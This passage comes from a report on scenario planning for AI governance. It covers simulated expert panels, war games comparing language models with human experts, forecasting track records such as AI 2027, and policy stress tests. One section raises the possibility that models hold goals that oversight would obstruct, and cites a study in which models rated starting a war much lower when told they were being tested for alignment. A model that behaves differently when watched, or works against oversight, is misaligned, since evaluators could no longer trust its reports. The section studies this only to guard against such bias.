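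1. Settle the scope, the dates and the panel's rules.
2. Choose the factors. The panel settled on 15.
3. Define three possible states for each factor, such as low, medium and high.
4. Score how each state of one factor affects each state of another, and rate the panel's confidence in each score from 1 to 5.
5. Agree on the starting states, the forbidden combinations and the size of the random shocks.

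Automation probably saves the most labour in the fourth phase, because fifteen factors form 210 ordered pairs and each pair needs nine scores, or 1,890 scores in total.

Ross and Ross then used the scores in a cross-impact balance analysis, which looks for combinations whose factors support one another. Fifteen factors with three states each have over 14 million combinations, so they simulated 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050, varying the scores at random each time and varying low-confidence scores more. If the variation follows a normal curve, a score of +2 with the lowest confidence has about a 9% chance of turning negative before any shocks, while one with the highest confidence has almost no chance. The model's own confidence therefore determined how much each score varied, and Ross and Ross report no test of whether that confidence was justified.

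Next, the model played ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and environmental groups, who compared four pathways and chose one. Each stakeholder set its own weights for criteria such as cost and fairness, but all ten used the same score for each pathway on each criterion. For example, a simulated consumer could give cost more weight than an investor did, but could not expect a pathway to cost more. The instructions also favoured pathways that reached net-zero emissions by 2050, so the choice of such a pathway is weak evidence of what real stakeholders would prefer. Three more simulated experts then turned the chosen pathway into figures for energy models, such as a carbon price.

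People can intervene at any stage, for example to replace a factor or correct a score, though in Ross and Ross's trial the model worked alone. People can also rerun the procedure with different experts, and Ross and Ross expect a new set of scenarios to take days instead of months.

Readers can trace each score to an argument in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. The finished story is still worth checking against them. In the chosen pathway, German climate policy tightens in 2045 because of a random draw in one simulation, but a reader of the story could easily mistake this for an expert's prediction.

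Ross and Ross do not compare the panel's judgements with those of human experts. Their trial shows that the procedure can run from start to finish, but not that it produces good scores. A modest test would be to have human specialists score a random hundred of the 1,890 cells without seeing the model's answers.

### Polyscene and the search for different endings

A language model can write ten fluent scenarios that all describe much the same future. *Polyscene*, by Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), addresses this by treating scenario planning as a search for diverse scenarios. Its program, which is not a language model, builds chains of events from explicit rules about what each actor can do and when. An analyst has to write these rules first.

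Two scenarios count as distinct only if they end with different outcomes for the critical uncertainties the analyst has chosen. Each scenario must also be free of contradictions, change something the organisation cares about, and end differently from what the organisation expected. It must also be plausible, which mainly means that events connect and actors have reasons for what they do. An actor counts as having a reason for an action if the action advances the actor's goals, responds to an action aimed at the actor, or prepares for another action that does either. The analyst therefore needs an actor map with goals precise enough for a computer to use.

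Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the search with a simplified version of Shell's oil scenarios. The two uncertainties are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out, and a chain may have at most three events. The program finds two endings:

- War breaks out, the US resupplies its ally, and the united cartel imposes an embargo.
- The cartel splits, and the economy grows in peace.

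The limit on length can exclude a future that nobody considers impossible. For example, a war with a divided cartel does not appear because it needs four events.

The program turns the rules into logical conditions and gives them to a solver, which rejects any chain that breaks a condition. The solver returns at most one chain for each ending. It does not rank the results by likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage.

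In the main test, Abdelwahed and colleagues described relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the US on 1 January 2021, mostly using a database of news reports. The six countries form 15 pairs, which allow 32,768 possible combinations of wars. The program found eight endings in 8.4 seconds on a laptop, using 65 kinds of action and a limit of five events. It found five endings with a limit of four events and 11 with a limit of seven.

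Five pairs were at war in at least one of the program's scenarios. Three of them had fought by January 2026 (Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel and Iran–US), and two had not (Iran–Ukraine and Russia–US). None of the ten pairs that were at peace in every scenario had fought by then.

Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time, but anyone who followed the news in 2020 could have done much better than that. Abdelwahed and colleagues published their rules when they already knew which wars had happened, so hindsight may have shaped the rules, although they used data from 2020 to set the thresholds for reading the news. They present the result as an illustration, not a standalone test.

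The chains of events were less convincing than the endings. In the scenario for the Russia–Ukraine war, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and threatens Russia before Russia attacks.

A second test, on shipping routes, included the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. The program missed the factory stoppages that followed, because reaching them required a longer chain of events. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail, but the program's rules did not include a railway, so its scenario sent ships around South America. An analyst who used Polyscene for AI would face the same problem with any actor or response missing from the rules.

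Language models can suggest events that an analyst has overlooked, but they cannot guarantee that a story is consistent with its own rules. A language model could propose actions, experts could correct the list, and the planner could then search for the endings those actions allow.

### Model players and human experts

The best direct comparison with experts used models that are now old. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same war game to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models. The players advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the second move, they had to respond when a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Each model simulated whole teams, including their discussions, and played 80 games in the final comparison.

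| Players | Actions out of 21 with no significant difference from the experts | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

The weakest model matched the experts on the most actions, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better substitute. Matching is also a lenient test, because with samples of this size, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could go undetected for an action that half the teams choose.

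The simulated discussions showed what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", even when the instructions stressed that players should disagree. Making every player a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. This is a serious fault in a simulated panel, because planners assemble panels to hear people with different backgrounds disagree.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in similar exercises, but compared them with graduate students. The four simulated crises included one over Taiwan and one in the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, about the same as the models' second-round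 rate.

The comparison was not quite fair to the models, because the students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas under the published prompt each model had to give its choices for both rounds in a single answer. The models' explanations strongly emphasized cooperation and stability and contained little adversarial reasoning. A planner who used the models to play hostile governments might therefore get scenarios that are too peaceful.

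An experiment on AI races shows why it is not enough for a language model to match people's average choices. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Unsafe choices increase the chance that the winner loses everything. The human players, who were not selected for expertise, chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in the first five rounds. GPT-5.4-nano was close at 54%, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%.

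The researchers then sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns. All 11 occurred among the human players, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into only two. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the 11, even though its average was humanlike. The choice of model could therefore determine whether a scenario's frontier developers look cautious or reckless, and using only one model could hide most of the ways people might behave.

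### What repetition can add

According to commentary in War on the Rocks, planners should judge AI players against real human play instead of perfection, because people are idiosyncratic and repeating a game with enough of them is expensive. Models could also take roles that go unfilled in human exercises, such as China's in many of RAND's games. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game that tested whether an off-the-shelf AI system could act credibly as a state. NATO defence attachés played against it in an Arctic crisis.

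Language models make it easy to repeat a game many times, which is most useful for comparing two versions of it, such as a treaty with and without inspections. If a model is too peaceful by the same amount in both versions, the bias cancels out in the comparison. The expert war game gives some support for this approach. Human teams responded to China's posture but not to the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproduced all three results. GPT-3.5 had matched the experts on the most individual actions, but unlike them it also responded to training.

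*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, a 2025 study of emergency preparedness, found that such simulations worked more as a way for people to reason together about complex situations than as forecasting tools.

Rerunning a panel of simulated experts cannot correct an error they all share. If the model has wrongly learned that export controls always slow a rival, all five of its experts may agree, and repeated runs will make the mistake look well supported. The formula for games run by the same facilitator applies here. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, five simulated experts provide as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 1.25. Nobody knows the true correlation, but agreement within such a panel is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate careers.

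Ross and Ross suggest that different models could play the different experts. This should help, although models from different companies learn from much of the same text. In the student simulations, agreement among the six models fell only slightly when the researchers added the human choices, from 0.41 to 0.39 (where 1 is perfect agreement). This small difference doesn't establish how much the models' errors overlap.

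Another approach is to base each simulated participant on a real person. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment, completed by 814 people, in which an AI agent interviewed a participant and then spoke for them in a discussion about AI policy. Its main hypotheses were about satisfaction and fairness, which do not show whether an agent represented someone accurately. Planners could do the same with experts and ask them to correct what their agents said, though this would reduce the savings.

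### A model's stake in AI governance

The Centre for Future Generations kept people with direct industry ties off its panel. A language model from a frontier developer has an even closer tie, because the developer chose how to train it and would have to obey many of the rules the model might assess. The model may also have its own goals that stricter oversight would obstruct. No published study appears to have tested whether the developer's interests or the model's own goals change its ratings of AI policy.

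The nearest evidence comes from a study of framing, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), which asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell.

Adding the sentence also reduced the number of models for which the chance of success was the most important factor from 17 to eight. For the other 12, civilian casualties came first. Framing can therefore distort a comparison between two versions of a game as well as the overall level of aggression. A question about AI safety rules may resemble an alignment test, which could make a simulated panel seem more supportive of the rules than the same models would be in another setting.

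Planners can test whether models favor their own developers by writing versions of a rule that differ only in which company it would restrict, then asking models from rival companies to rate how harmful each version is. If each model rates the rule as more harmful when it applies to its own developer, the panel has a conflict of interest. This test would not reveal a bias that all the models share, such as exaggerating the harm of any limit on AI, so planners would still need independent human ratings of the same rules.

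## How well scenarios and actor forecasts have performed

An accurate forecast does not help the people who commissioned it if they ignore it. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how the New Zealand company Contact Energy tried to predict its rivals' behavior in a new electricity market around 1999. Its executives played the rival companies in a series of trading simulations, but they ignored the results because these were so different from what they believed. The simulations turned out to be right, and ignoring them proved costly.

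Scenarios can be judged separately on whether their events happened and on whether the people who used them made better decisions. Researchers have much more evidence on the first question.

### Testing role-play on real conflicts

Kesten Green compared three ways of forecasting what the parties to a conflict will decide. He used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, each with a short description and a list of possible decisions. Some participants read the material and chose the decision they thought most likely. Others each took a role and acted out the conflict until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Nearly all the people in both groups were students or others with no special knowledge of the conflicts. Green also emailed the material to 558 people, mostly members of game theory societies, and 21 of them returned forecasts.

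The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts. The "Chance" column shows how often someone would be right by picking from the list at random.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A manufacturer's proposal to a distributor | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
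| A steel company's board, over new plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company and its customers | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses and hospital managers, over pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The game theorists' average depends heavily on the drug company case, in which nobody played the customers and the directors had only to agree among themselves. Excluding that case, *Role Play Works* reports accuracy of 28% for game theorists, the same as chance, compared with 27% for unaided judgement and 61% for role-play.

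Green then added conflicts of the types that game theorists said they preferred. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports results for eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research. Game theorists' forecasts were right 31% of the time, compared with 32% for students using their own judgement and 62% for role-players.

The number of conflicts matters more here than the number of forecasts, because everyone who forecasts the same conflict faces the same difficulties. Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six of the original conflicts, which would happen only once in 64 times if the two methods were equally good. Role-play beat the game theorists in five of the six, and a result at least that good would happen by luck about 11% of the time.

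Repeating a role-play with several groups also helped. In five of the six conflicts, most groups reached the real decision, so the majority forecast was wrong only about the artists. The drug company conflict was the only one in which a majority of the game theorists were right, although exactly half were right about the nurses.

Expertise seems to have mattered little. For the steel company, Green gave some groups a chairman he picked as a natural leader and finance staff who were good with numbers, but these groups did about as well as the others. In his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, he also tested structured analogies, in which forecasters work systematically from similar past conflicts. These forecasters were right 45% of the time, compared with about a third for experts who used no formal method. Structured analogies are therefore a cheap alternative for planners who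 cannot assemble enough players.

These results support using role-play to forecast a single negotiation over AI, such as whether two governments will accept inspections. They offer less support for games that cover a decade. If players got each decision right 64% of the time, and the decisions were independent, they would get five in a row right only 11% of the time. Green's participants also chose from a list that always included the real decision, which nobody can guarantee for an ongoing conflict. The best response to an AI crisis may be one that no planner has listed.

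### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Scenario planning might improve a decision even if none of the scenarios come true, because it could make people less attached to one expected future. But it might also do harm, because a detailed story is easy to imagine and therefore easy to believe.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found evidence in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that working through scenarios can harm experts' judgment. He asked experts to judge the chances of various futures for countries such as Canada, and had them work through detailed scenarios. They raised their estimates for so many incompatible futures that the totals exceeded 100%. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts who drew on many ideas, although they were usually the better forecasters.

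People can easily raise their estimate of an outcome just by imagining ways it could happen. Suppose an official gives a US–China treaty on AI a 30% chance. She then imagines it following an accident, a change of government or a financial crisis, and judges each route to have a 15% chance. If the three cannot overlap, she has raised her estimate to 45% without learning anything new. A group can guard against this by first writing down the probability of the broad outcome, then making the probabilities of the separate routes add up to it.

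Other experiments have found benefits. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning weakened the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. Wider ranges help most people, whose ranges are too narrow, but can make a well-judged estimate needlessly vague. Average confidence barely changed in Brundage's Oxford workshop, which had only 11 participants. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision as mixed.

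Even the encouraging experiments measure judgements made during or soon after an exercise, not whether an organisation's plans worked years later. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its AI scenarios and regularly ask for them. Officials evidently find them useful, but that doesn't show that the scenarios improved policy.

A government could test whether scenarios improve plans by randomly assigning half of a group of similar policy teams to use them. Some years later, assessors who did not know which teams had used scenarios could judge how well each plan had coped with events.

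### The record of Bueno de Mesquita's models

Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining models, which calculate a decision from the actors' positions, influence and salience, have a strong reputation for accuracy. Much of it comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. In a Hoover Institution profile, Feder says the CIA used the older model to forecast scores of issues in advance and found it right 90% of the time. He later told Science News, in *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, that he had used it well over a thousand times, and that it was more than 90% accurate and always right when it disagreed with the experts.

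Making the forecasts in advance is a real strength, since nobody could adjust the model to fit the result. But 90% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts were right. If the model was right on 90% of issues, and on every issue where it disagreed with the experts, then the experts were right on

90% − the share of issues on which they disagreed.

If the model and the experts disagreed on 5% of issues, the experts were right 85% of the time. The size of the improvement therefore depends on how often they disagreed, which is missing from the two headline claims. In an article for the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, Feder reported that conventional analysis was also right about 90% of the time. The model's advantage was that its forecasts were more specific.

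The definition of a hit matters just as much. Suppose the outcome of an issue is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. If a forecast counts as correct when it is within 10 points of the outcome, guesses drawn evenly at random from the scale will be right 19% of the time. If the margin is 25 points, they will be right 44% of the time, and someone who always guesses 50 will be right half the time. A forecast that a government will "compromise on licensing" might pass the looser test and still be useless to a company that needs to know whether the licence will apply to it.

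Science News lists several of the best-known successes, including forecasts of Iran's leadership after Khomeini and France's narrow vote for the Maastricht Treaty. Readers cannot judge such a list unless they know how many forecasts it was selected from. In one item, Bueno de Mesquita is said to have foreseen China's recovery of Hong Kong 12 years before it happened in 1997. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Britain had signed a treaty in December 1984, slightly more than 12 years before the handover, agreeing to return the territory. It was harder to forecast how China would govern Hong Kong afterwards.

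Tetlock objected that Bueno de Mesquita's models had built up their record in government and business, where outsiders could not examine it. Bueno de Mesquita replied in *Judging Judgment* that peer-reviewed publications contain hundreds of his real-time forecasts, and that his models had beaten both expert judgement and rival models. The two men agree that the right test is a published comparison with experts and rival models.

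In his 2011 tests on European Union decisions, Bueno de Mesquita reported that his newer model beat its competitors in most comparisons, but one critical input varied in only nine cases, so the tests could show little about what that input adds. Christopher Achen found that a simple weighted mean does about as well as elaborate models on such decisions, which makes it a demanding baseline. Anyone who uses a bargaining model on an AI law should also calculate the weighted mean and explain why the model's answer deserves more trust.

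Green's experiments do not settle whether role-playing forecasts better than Bueno de Mesquita's models. Green's game theorists received a few pages of description and used whatever approach they liked, while Bueno de Mesquita's models use ratings from people who know the issue well. A fair test would have both the model and a group of role-players forecast the same unresolved negotiations.

### AI scenarios that people have scored

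Most AI scenarios are too vague to score. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, has written two exceptions. The first, *What 2026 Looks Like*, appeared in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. It also lists some errors, such as the prediction that AI would first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, when this happened in late 2022.

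That praise comes from one of Kokotajlo's co-authors. An earlier grading, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, was more systematic. It scored each prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 meant that people already knew it and 5 meant that no existing trend pointed to it. Without a difficulty score, a writer can get high marks by predicting the obvious. The evaluator found the predictions generally very impressive, but spent only about an hour on the scores and relied mostly on intuition.

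The second scenario, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes AI that automates coding, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027. Unlike the British and Brussels teams, Kokotajlo's team was trying to predict accurately. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were later.

In February 2026, the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They converted each numerical result into a pace. If the scenario expected something to take six months and it took twelve, the pace was 0.5. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of about 65%, with these results among others:

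| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation for OpenAI | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The scenario appeared 33 months before the end of 2027. At 65% of its predicted pace, reaching the point it forecast for that date would take about 51 months, until mid-2029. The authors thought it would probably take somewhat longer because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

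The overall figure depends on how the authors combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged within categories first to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%.

One chart in the original forecast also contained an error. The time horizon for coding tasks, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on the published chart but 1.04 times the pace the authors' model implied. The authors disclosed both figures.

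The grades also changed quickly. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% of the predicted pace. In a reply on the website Second Thoughts, they said that OpenAI's valuation, which they had earlier scored at 44% of the predicted pace, was now about on trend. A company's valuation jumps when investors agree a new deal, so grades made the month before and the month after a deal can differ greatly.

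A scenario's accuracy is easier to judge against that of other forecasts. Respondents to a 2025 survey, which Epoch AI analysed in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, also overestimated SWE-bench performance, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. But they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half, a mistake *AI 2027* avoided for OpenAI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and most AI experts had expected too little. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress on most of its numerical measures, but many of the forecasters who considered it wild underestimated progress.

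### The November 2026 update

After the AI Futures Project published the scenario, its members' expected dates became later during 2025. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and an August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. In February the same group had judged that AI's contribution to AI research was behind the scenario's schedule.

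All the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The update supports the original story but counts against the group's forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had assigned less than a 4% chance to such a large acceleration by November. Across many predictions, some 4% events will happen, so this one result doesn't discredit the model. But it is a reason not to treat the new dates as more certain than the old ones.

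The evidence is also narrow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company removed the most important data from the published report. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

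Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test results overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, which is messier than the tests. According to his analysis of OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam and *AI 2027* may both be partly right, because AI could greatly speed up the well-defined parts of research while people still do much of the rest. Planners who use *AI 2027* as a benchmark should therefore say which measure they are following.

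### What governments and companies did

Both of Kokotajlo's scenarios also forecast how actors would behave, and their record on this is harder to summarise. The 2021 essay correctly expected the US to restrict chip exports to China, but it put the restrictions in mid-2024, about a year and a half too late. That error would have mattered a great deal to a Chinese company deciding when to stockpile chips. The essay also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which Astral Codex Ten says did not happen.

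*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading American company was only zero to two months ahead. This error matters because a company with a nine-month lead can pause for half a year and stay ahead, while a company with a two-month lead cannot. Someone who planned a voluntary pause around the scenario would have relied on one company's restraint, when the pause needed several companies to agree.

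In *AI 2027*, the US government begins in early 2027 to work with AI companies much as it does with defence contractors, at about the time China steals the leading American model. The real government intervened earlier and in a different way. In 2026 it banned Anthropic from the Pentagon and later forced the company to suspend its most advanced models. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that Washington would intervene, but it would have led readers to expect the government to treat a leading developer as a partner, not an opponent.

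Outside assessments suggest that the scenario's account of security and politics has held up at least as well as its numerical forecasts. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* followed 53 predictions and by April 2026 rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track. Many predictions about computing power and test scores had fallen behind schedule, while several about security and governance had come true early. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's AI reached that level. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had considered the scenario far-fetched in 2025, wrote a year later that its account of what the companies and the US government were doing was close to reality.

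These qualitative grades deserve less weight than the numerical ones. The scenario predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The authors did not find especially heavy use of this kind, but they counted the "spirit" of the prediction as correct because people were using agents more autonomously. They also admitted that one passage was already true when they wrote it. Fair-minded graders could easily disagree about such cases, and the authors have an interest in the result.

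### How the British scenarios aged

The British government's scenarios make no predictions that can be scored, but the June 2026 revision shows which parts of the 2023 set had lasted. The Government Office for Science kept the original five uncertainties, apart from separating out labour displacement. It moved limits on progress, such as shortages of data, from the uncertainty about ownership to the one about capability. It also renamed four of the five, changing "safety" to "security", for example. The evidence behind the uncertainties went out of date much faster, and the team rewrote all of it.

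A good list of questions can therefore stay useful after the answers are out of date. The evidence for this is somewhat weaker than it seems, because the same office wrote the list and judged that it still worked, and because headings as broad as "capability" and "global cooperation" would stay relevant after almost any change in the world.

The range of outcomes held up less well than the headings. At the low end of capability in the 2023 set, AI in 2030 would only respond to requests under human oversight. By 2026, the office was describing AI systems that already operated with high autonomy. Half of the 32 original combinations included that low end, so a department that planned for one of them would have been preparing for less autonomous AI than already existed in 2026.

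The AI capabilities that the office took as its starting point were also changing as it wrote. Its 2026 report cites METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. If the trend continued, the figure had more than doubled again by the time the report came out in June.

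In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. This figure is not directly comparable with the other two because METR measured it on newer and harder tasks. If it were, the rise from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would suggest that progress had slowed sharply, to one doubling about every eight months. METR estimated a doubling every 3.6 months, which would have turned 12 hours into about 68 on an unchanged set of tasks. A department that quotes a time horizon in its plans should record the date and the set of tasks beside it, and look up the current figure before each exercise.

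## Testing a governance proposal against several futures

The stress test, also called wind tunnelling, is the last step of scenario planning. It can be a two-hour workshop with four or five scenarios, or a computer search through thousands of simulated futures.

### The stress-test workshop

The toolkit from the Government Office for Science suggests up to 16 participants and four steps. A facilitator introduces the scenarios, then explains the policy options and their aims. Participants split into groups, ideally one for each scenario, and spend an hour judging every option as if they lived in that world. They then compare their verdicts in a table with the options down the side and the scenarios across the top. The office's worksheet for facilitators, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), reminds groups not to change a scenario to make a policy work better in it.

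In the toolkit, a group can call an option robust, redundant or in need of modification. The office's blank table, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), replaces "redundant" with "will not work", which is a different verdict. For example, a government may not need to license large training runs if AI progress stalls, which is a reason to wait. If developers move abroad, it may need the licensing rule but be unable to enforce it, which is a reason to redesign the policy. Groups should therefore keep the two verdicts separate.

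Suppose a government with frontier developers on its territory tests such a licence in the five British scenarios. The groups might reach these verdicts:

| Scenario | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Not needed yet | Progress slows and existing security contains most harms |
| Open Frontier | Modify | Anyone can download models nearly as good as the licensed ones, so the government also needs rules on their release |
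| Augmented Growth | Robust | The licence gives legal force to standards that allies already share |
| Transformation Economy | Modify | Two companies dominate, and the cost of a licence could keep competitors out |
| Take-Off | Will not work | The government is a partner in the leading project and does not want to slow it down |

The reasons for the verdicts are more useful than the verdicts themselves because they suggest adding rules on release, lowering the cost for small companies and preparing a separate plan for Take-Off.

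One weakness of this format is that each group judges only one scenario. If the Take-Off group happens to be stricter than the others, the policy will look worse in Take-Off than it should. Having two groups swap scenarios for one of the options would help reveal such a difference. The toolkit also warns facilitators about groupthink and about participants who defend a favoured policy. It calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and says a complex policy may need several.

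Workshops are also hard for others to repeat. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) replaced the discussion with documents and fixed rules. The study checked whether 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia provided an answer in 15 situations. The situations were grouped into five families of three, and within each family AI took over more and more of the same activity. In one family, AI first helped a student draft work, then produced an assessment for the student, and finally completed a semester's work by itself.

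The documents passed only if they provided all four of the following: someone with the authority to decide, a usable procedure, safeguards and a way to appeal. Of the 75 combinations of university and situation, 20 passed: 16 of the 25 in which AI only assisted, four of the 25 in which it acted on someone's behalf, and none of the 25 in which it acted largely alone. In 50 combinations, the documents mentioned a responsible role only in general terms and didn't say enough about how that person should decide.

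Poudyal coded every case alone, and the method tests universities' written policies, not how they would act. But it shows which cases a policy doesn't settle, and legislators could use it on a draft law. They could ask who must apply for the licence if a company starts a training run, if it hires another company to do so, and if one of its AI systems starts a run without being told to.

### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

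A handful of scenarios can easily miss the combination of conditions that would defeat a plan. RAND researchers developed robust decision making, which uses a computer model to calculate how a plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts then look for what the failures have in common. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that this reverses the usual analysis. Analysts start with a plan and ask what would have to be true for it to fail, rather than predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it.

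The first example is a water agency in Southern California. In 2005, the agency planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, but did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, and it failed in 120 of them. RAND counted the plan as a failure if its total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

The analysts had varied six uncertain factors, and a combination of three explained the plan's failures: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching groundwater fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The plan performed reasonably well unless all three happened together, so workshop participants who considered them one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

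RAND then tested a version in which the agency would compare supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a set threshold. This reduced the failures from 120 to about 30. Adding immediate investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years reduced them to 25, and the agency chose this version. Nearly all the improvement depends on future managers keeping the promise to monitor and respond.

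The count of 120 failures depends on which futures the analysts put into the sample. A sample with more dry futures would have produced more failures, so the count does not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

The result in the second example depended on how one actor would behave. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know whether it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the two most important were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the guarantee would be costly, but they had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and almost any other assumption would have reversed their conclusion.

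Analysts can use robust decision making only if they have a model that connects a policy to its results. A water agency has one, because engineers understand reservoirs and pipes. Nobody has an accepted model of how a licence would affect an AI race, so a computer search would mostly explore the modellers' own assumptions. For broad questions about AI, a workshop is usually the better choice, especially while officials are still deciding what the options are. Robust decision making suits narrower questions with measurable parts, such as how many inspectors a licensing office needs or what a computing subsidy would cost.

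In a 2024 essay for Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, Corin Katzke estimates that people can reason through every combination of about four to six factors at most. His example is a study by Hua and Belfield on whether European competition law would still work as AI develops. Their factors had 486 combinations, so they assessed the law against each factor separately. This made the task manageable but could not show how the factors acted together, and it was factors acting together that decided the outcome of the Californian water plan.

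### The licence in four futures

A small search needs only a spreadsheet. In the invented case used earlier to explain MACTOR, Government A wants a licence for large training runs (+2), Developer B opposes it (−2) and rival government C mildly supports it (+1). Weighting these positions by the actors' influence totals of 7, 6 and 6 gives the licence a support total of +8.

Now suppose B pulls ahead of its rivals. Both governments come to depend on its models, so its direct influence on A rises from 2 to 4 and on C from 1 to 3. With indirect influence included, the totals become 9 for A, 11 for B and 6 for C. A's total rises too because A can now put more pressure on C through B. Support for the licence falls to

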